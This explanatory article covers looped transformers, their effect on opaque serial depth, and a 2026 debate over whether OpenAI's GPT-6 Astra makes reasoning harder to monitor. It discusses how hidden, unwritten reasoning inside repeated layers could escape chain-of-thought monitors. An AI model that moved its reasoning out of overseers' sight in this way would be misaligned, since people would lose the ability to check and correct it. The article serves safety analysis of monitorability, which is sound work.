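A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. In Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from 2026, each token passes through 22 layers and then through the same 22 layers again. The model has the depth of 44 layers but stores the weights of only 22. It does as much computation as a model with 44 different layers, and each pass needs its own keys and values in the cache.

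Looping could help with questions like the one about John Lennon's wife. A linking fact that appears late in the first pass can go through the early layers again in the second, much as it did when Biran and colleagues moved the state back by hand. Looping also adds to opaque serial depth, since running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 ordinary layers once.

Some models can vary the number of loops. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two layers at the start, four that loop, and two at the end. At 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. They varied the number of loops at random during training, so the finished model can run with few or many.

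The extra loops helped more on some tasks than others. On HellaSwag's questions about how a situation continues, accuracy mostly stopped improving after about eight loops. On school maths problems and programming tasks, it kept improving beyond that.

If an answer settles after eight loops and the model runs 32, the other 24 loops add 96 layers' worth of computation without changing the top token, though they might still change its probability. The point where the answer settles is easier to find than in an ordinary transformer. Training used many different loop counts, so the model's own last layers learned to turn the state after any number of loops into a prediction, which reduces the need for a separate lens.

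Geiping and colleagues let a looped model stop early. The model compares its next-token probabilities after successive loops and moves on to the next token once they hardly change. This is stricter than waiting for the top token to stop changing, because the whole distribution has to be nearly stable. Like any early-exit rule, it can still stop too soon, since further loops might have changed the prediction.

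Too many loops can also do harm. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithmic Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained small looped networks on puzzles such as mazes and found that their solutions could deteriorate if the networks kept running. They called this overthinking, as Kaya and colleagues had before them. Part of their remedy was to give the network the original problem again at every loop. Geiping and colleagues' model has a similar safeguard, since it feeds the output of its first two layers into every loop. The puzzle networks weren't language models, so these results don't show how common the problem is in models that write text.

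Computing demands often set the limit first. Nanbeige's developers found that going beyond two passes brought only small improvements and made training slower and less stable. Ouro, ByteDance's 2.6-billion-parameter model, runs 48 layers four times and has a learned gate that chooses which pass supplies the answer. But at least one released version of the software runs all four passes before the gate chooses, so it saves no time when a token's answer settles in the first pass.

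Developers have reasons to use loops even if they don't want silent reasoning. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) found that looping hardly changed how much a model of a given size could memorise but improved its results on multi-step maths problems. *SMELT* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, total size and cache. The looped models, which ran the middle half of their layers twice, predicted text as well as the ordinary ones with an estimated 7% to 18% less training computation.

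Letting the loops in a looped model share one section of the cache would matter far more for hidden reasoning. Normally each loop has its own section, so a result from loop 20 can reach later tokens only from their loop 20 onward. Geiping and colleagues also describe a shared version, in which the first loop at one token could read what the last loop stored at the previous token, so the chain of computation could grow with every token. Sheffield and colleagues class this version as much deeper than an ordinary looped transformer because its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

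### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, would make less of the model's thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Greenblatt responded that if the report was right, the technique might be the worst setback for AI safety so far. "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in internal vectors that people can't read.

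Looping adds computation before each token, but a looped model can still write out its reasoning. OpenAI's Astra, for example, writes out chains of thought, which OpenAI monitors. Kahn (2026) overstated the effect of looping in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, which said that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The statement doesn't mention loops, and it would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. But Kahn reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited its use of the looped design to keep the reasoning legible.

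The factor of two compares Astra with GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and may understate the increase over more recent models. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Depth has grown so slowly in open models that even a doubling would equal years of normal growth. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these comparisons, because the company has not published GPT-4's depth.

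Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but said it left the main questions open. The first is whether OpenAI may have set the number of loops low for now and could get a better model by raising it, with little or no further training. The second is whether Astra can do much more within a single forward pass than earlier models. The third is whether the new design makes it natural for developers to increase depth in later models far more than they otherwise would. Greenblatt would be much less worried if additional loops turned out to bring little benefit.

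Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, objected to the whole argument from limited depth. Irving had asked experts on circuit complexity, the branch of theory from which opaque serial depth comes, and they so far agreed that a depth limit gives real assurance only if it is very low. Irving argued that a limit in the hundreds is "a fake bound". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* assumes that Irving meant hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed that number of operations.

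Irving's objection also applies to ordinary transformers. Theoretical results show that some problems need a long chain of steps, but not that all dangerous reasoning does. Like the theorems about filler tokens, these proofs also establish little about problems of a fixed size, and a particular plan might fit comfortably into 80 or 120 layers.

The post cites an estimate, from experiments on open models, that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning, measured by how long the task takes people. At that rate, a model with twice the layers could handle tasks about six times as long. The post's author, who worked on the study, isn't very confident in the exact figure and expects repeated layers to add less than new ones.

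Others replied that looping itself shouldn't matter. The pseudonymous commentator thebes argued that a 32-layer model run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. The post's author agrees that models of equal depth pose equal risk, and guesses that the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor because reusing weights restricts what it can compute.

The same author still worries more about looped models in general than about ordinary ones. Adding layers makes pretraining slower and more expensive, and an ordinary model's depth is fixed once training ends. But a company can train a looped model with few loops and raise the number later. Geiping and colleagues' model could use 64 loops effectively, although it had rarely run that many in training. On this view, thebes is right about two models of the same depth, but developers are more likely to build a very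 deep looped model than a very deep ordinary one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. He asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Opaque serial depth could be part of such a standard if companies agreed on how to count it.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

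OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company called the decline in monitorability serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth could have contributed significantly. Before the release, Pachocki said that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

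In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) gave more detail about those reasons. It found that some changes to the architecture improve a model's ability to reason without written steps, and so does lower perplexity after pretraining, which means the model predicts text better. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

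Draganover argues that improvements in perplexity consistently make models better at working without written reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish how the two are related. If that pattern holds, models could do more silent reasoning without getting deeper, because better training may fit more useful steps into the same number of layers. This could partly explain Greenblatt's results on two-fact questions, where scores rose from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro during years in which open models, at least, barely got deeper. The depths of those two closed models aren't public, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the improvement came from extra layers and how much from better use of them.
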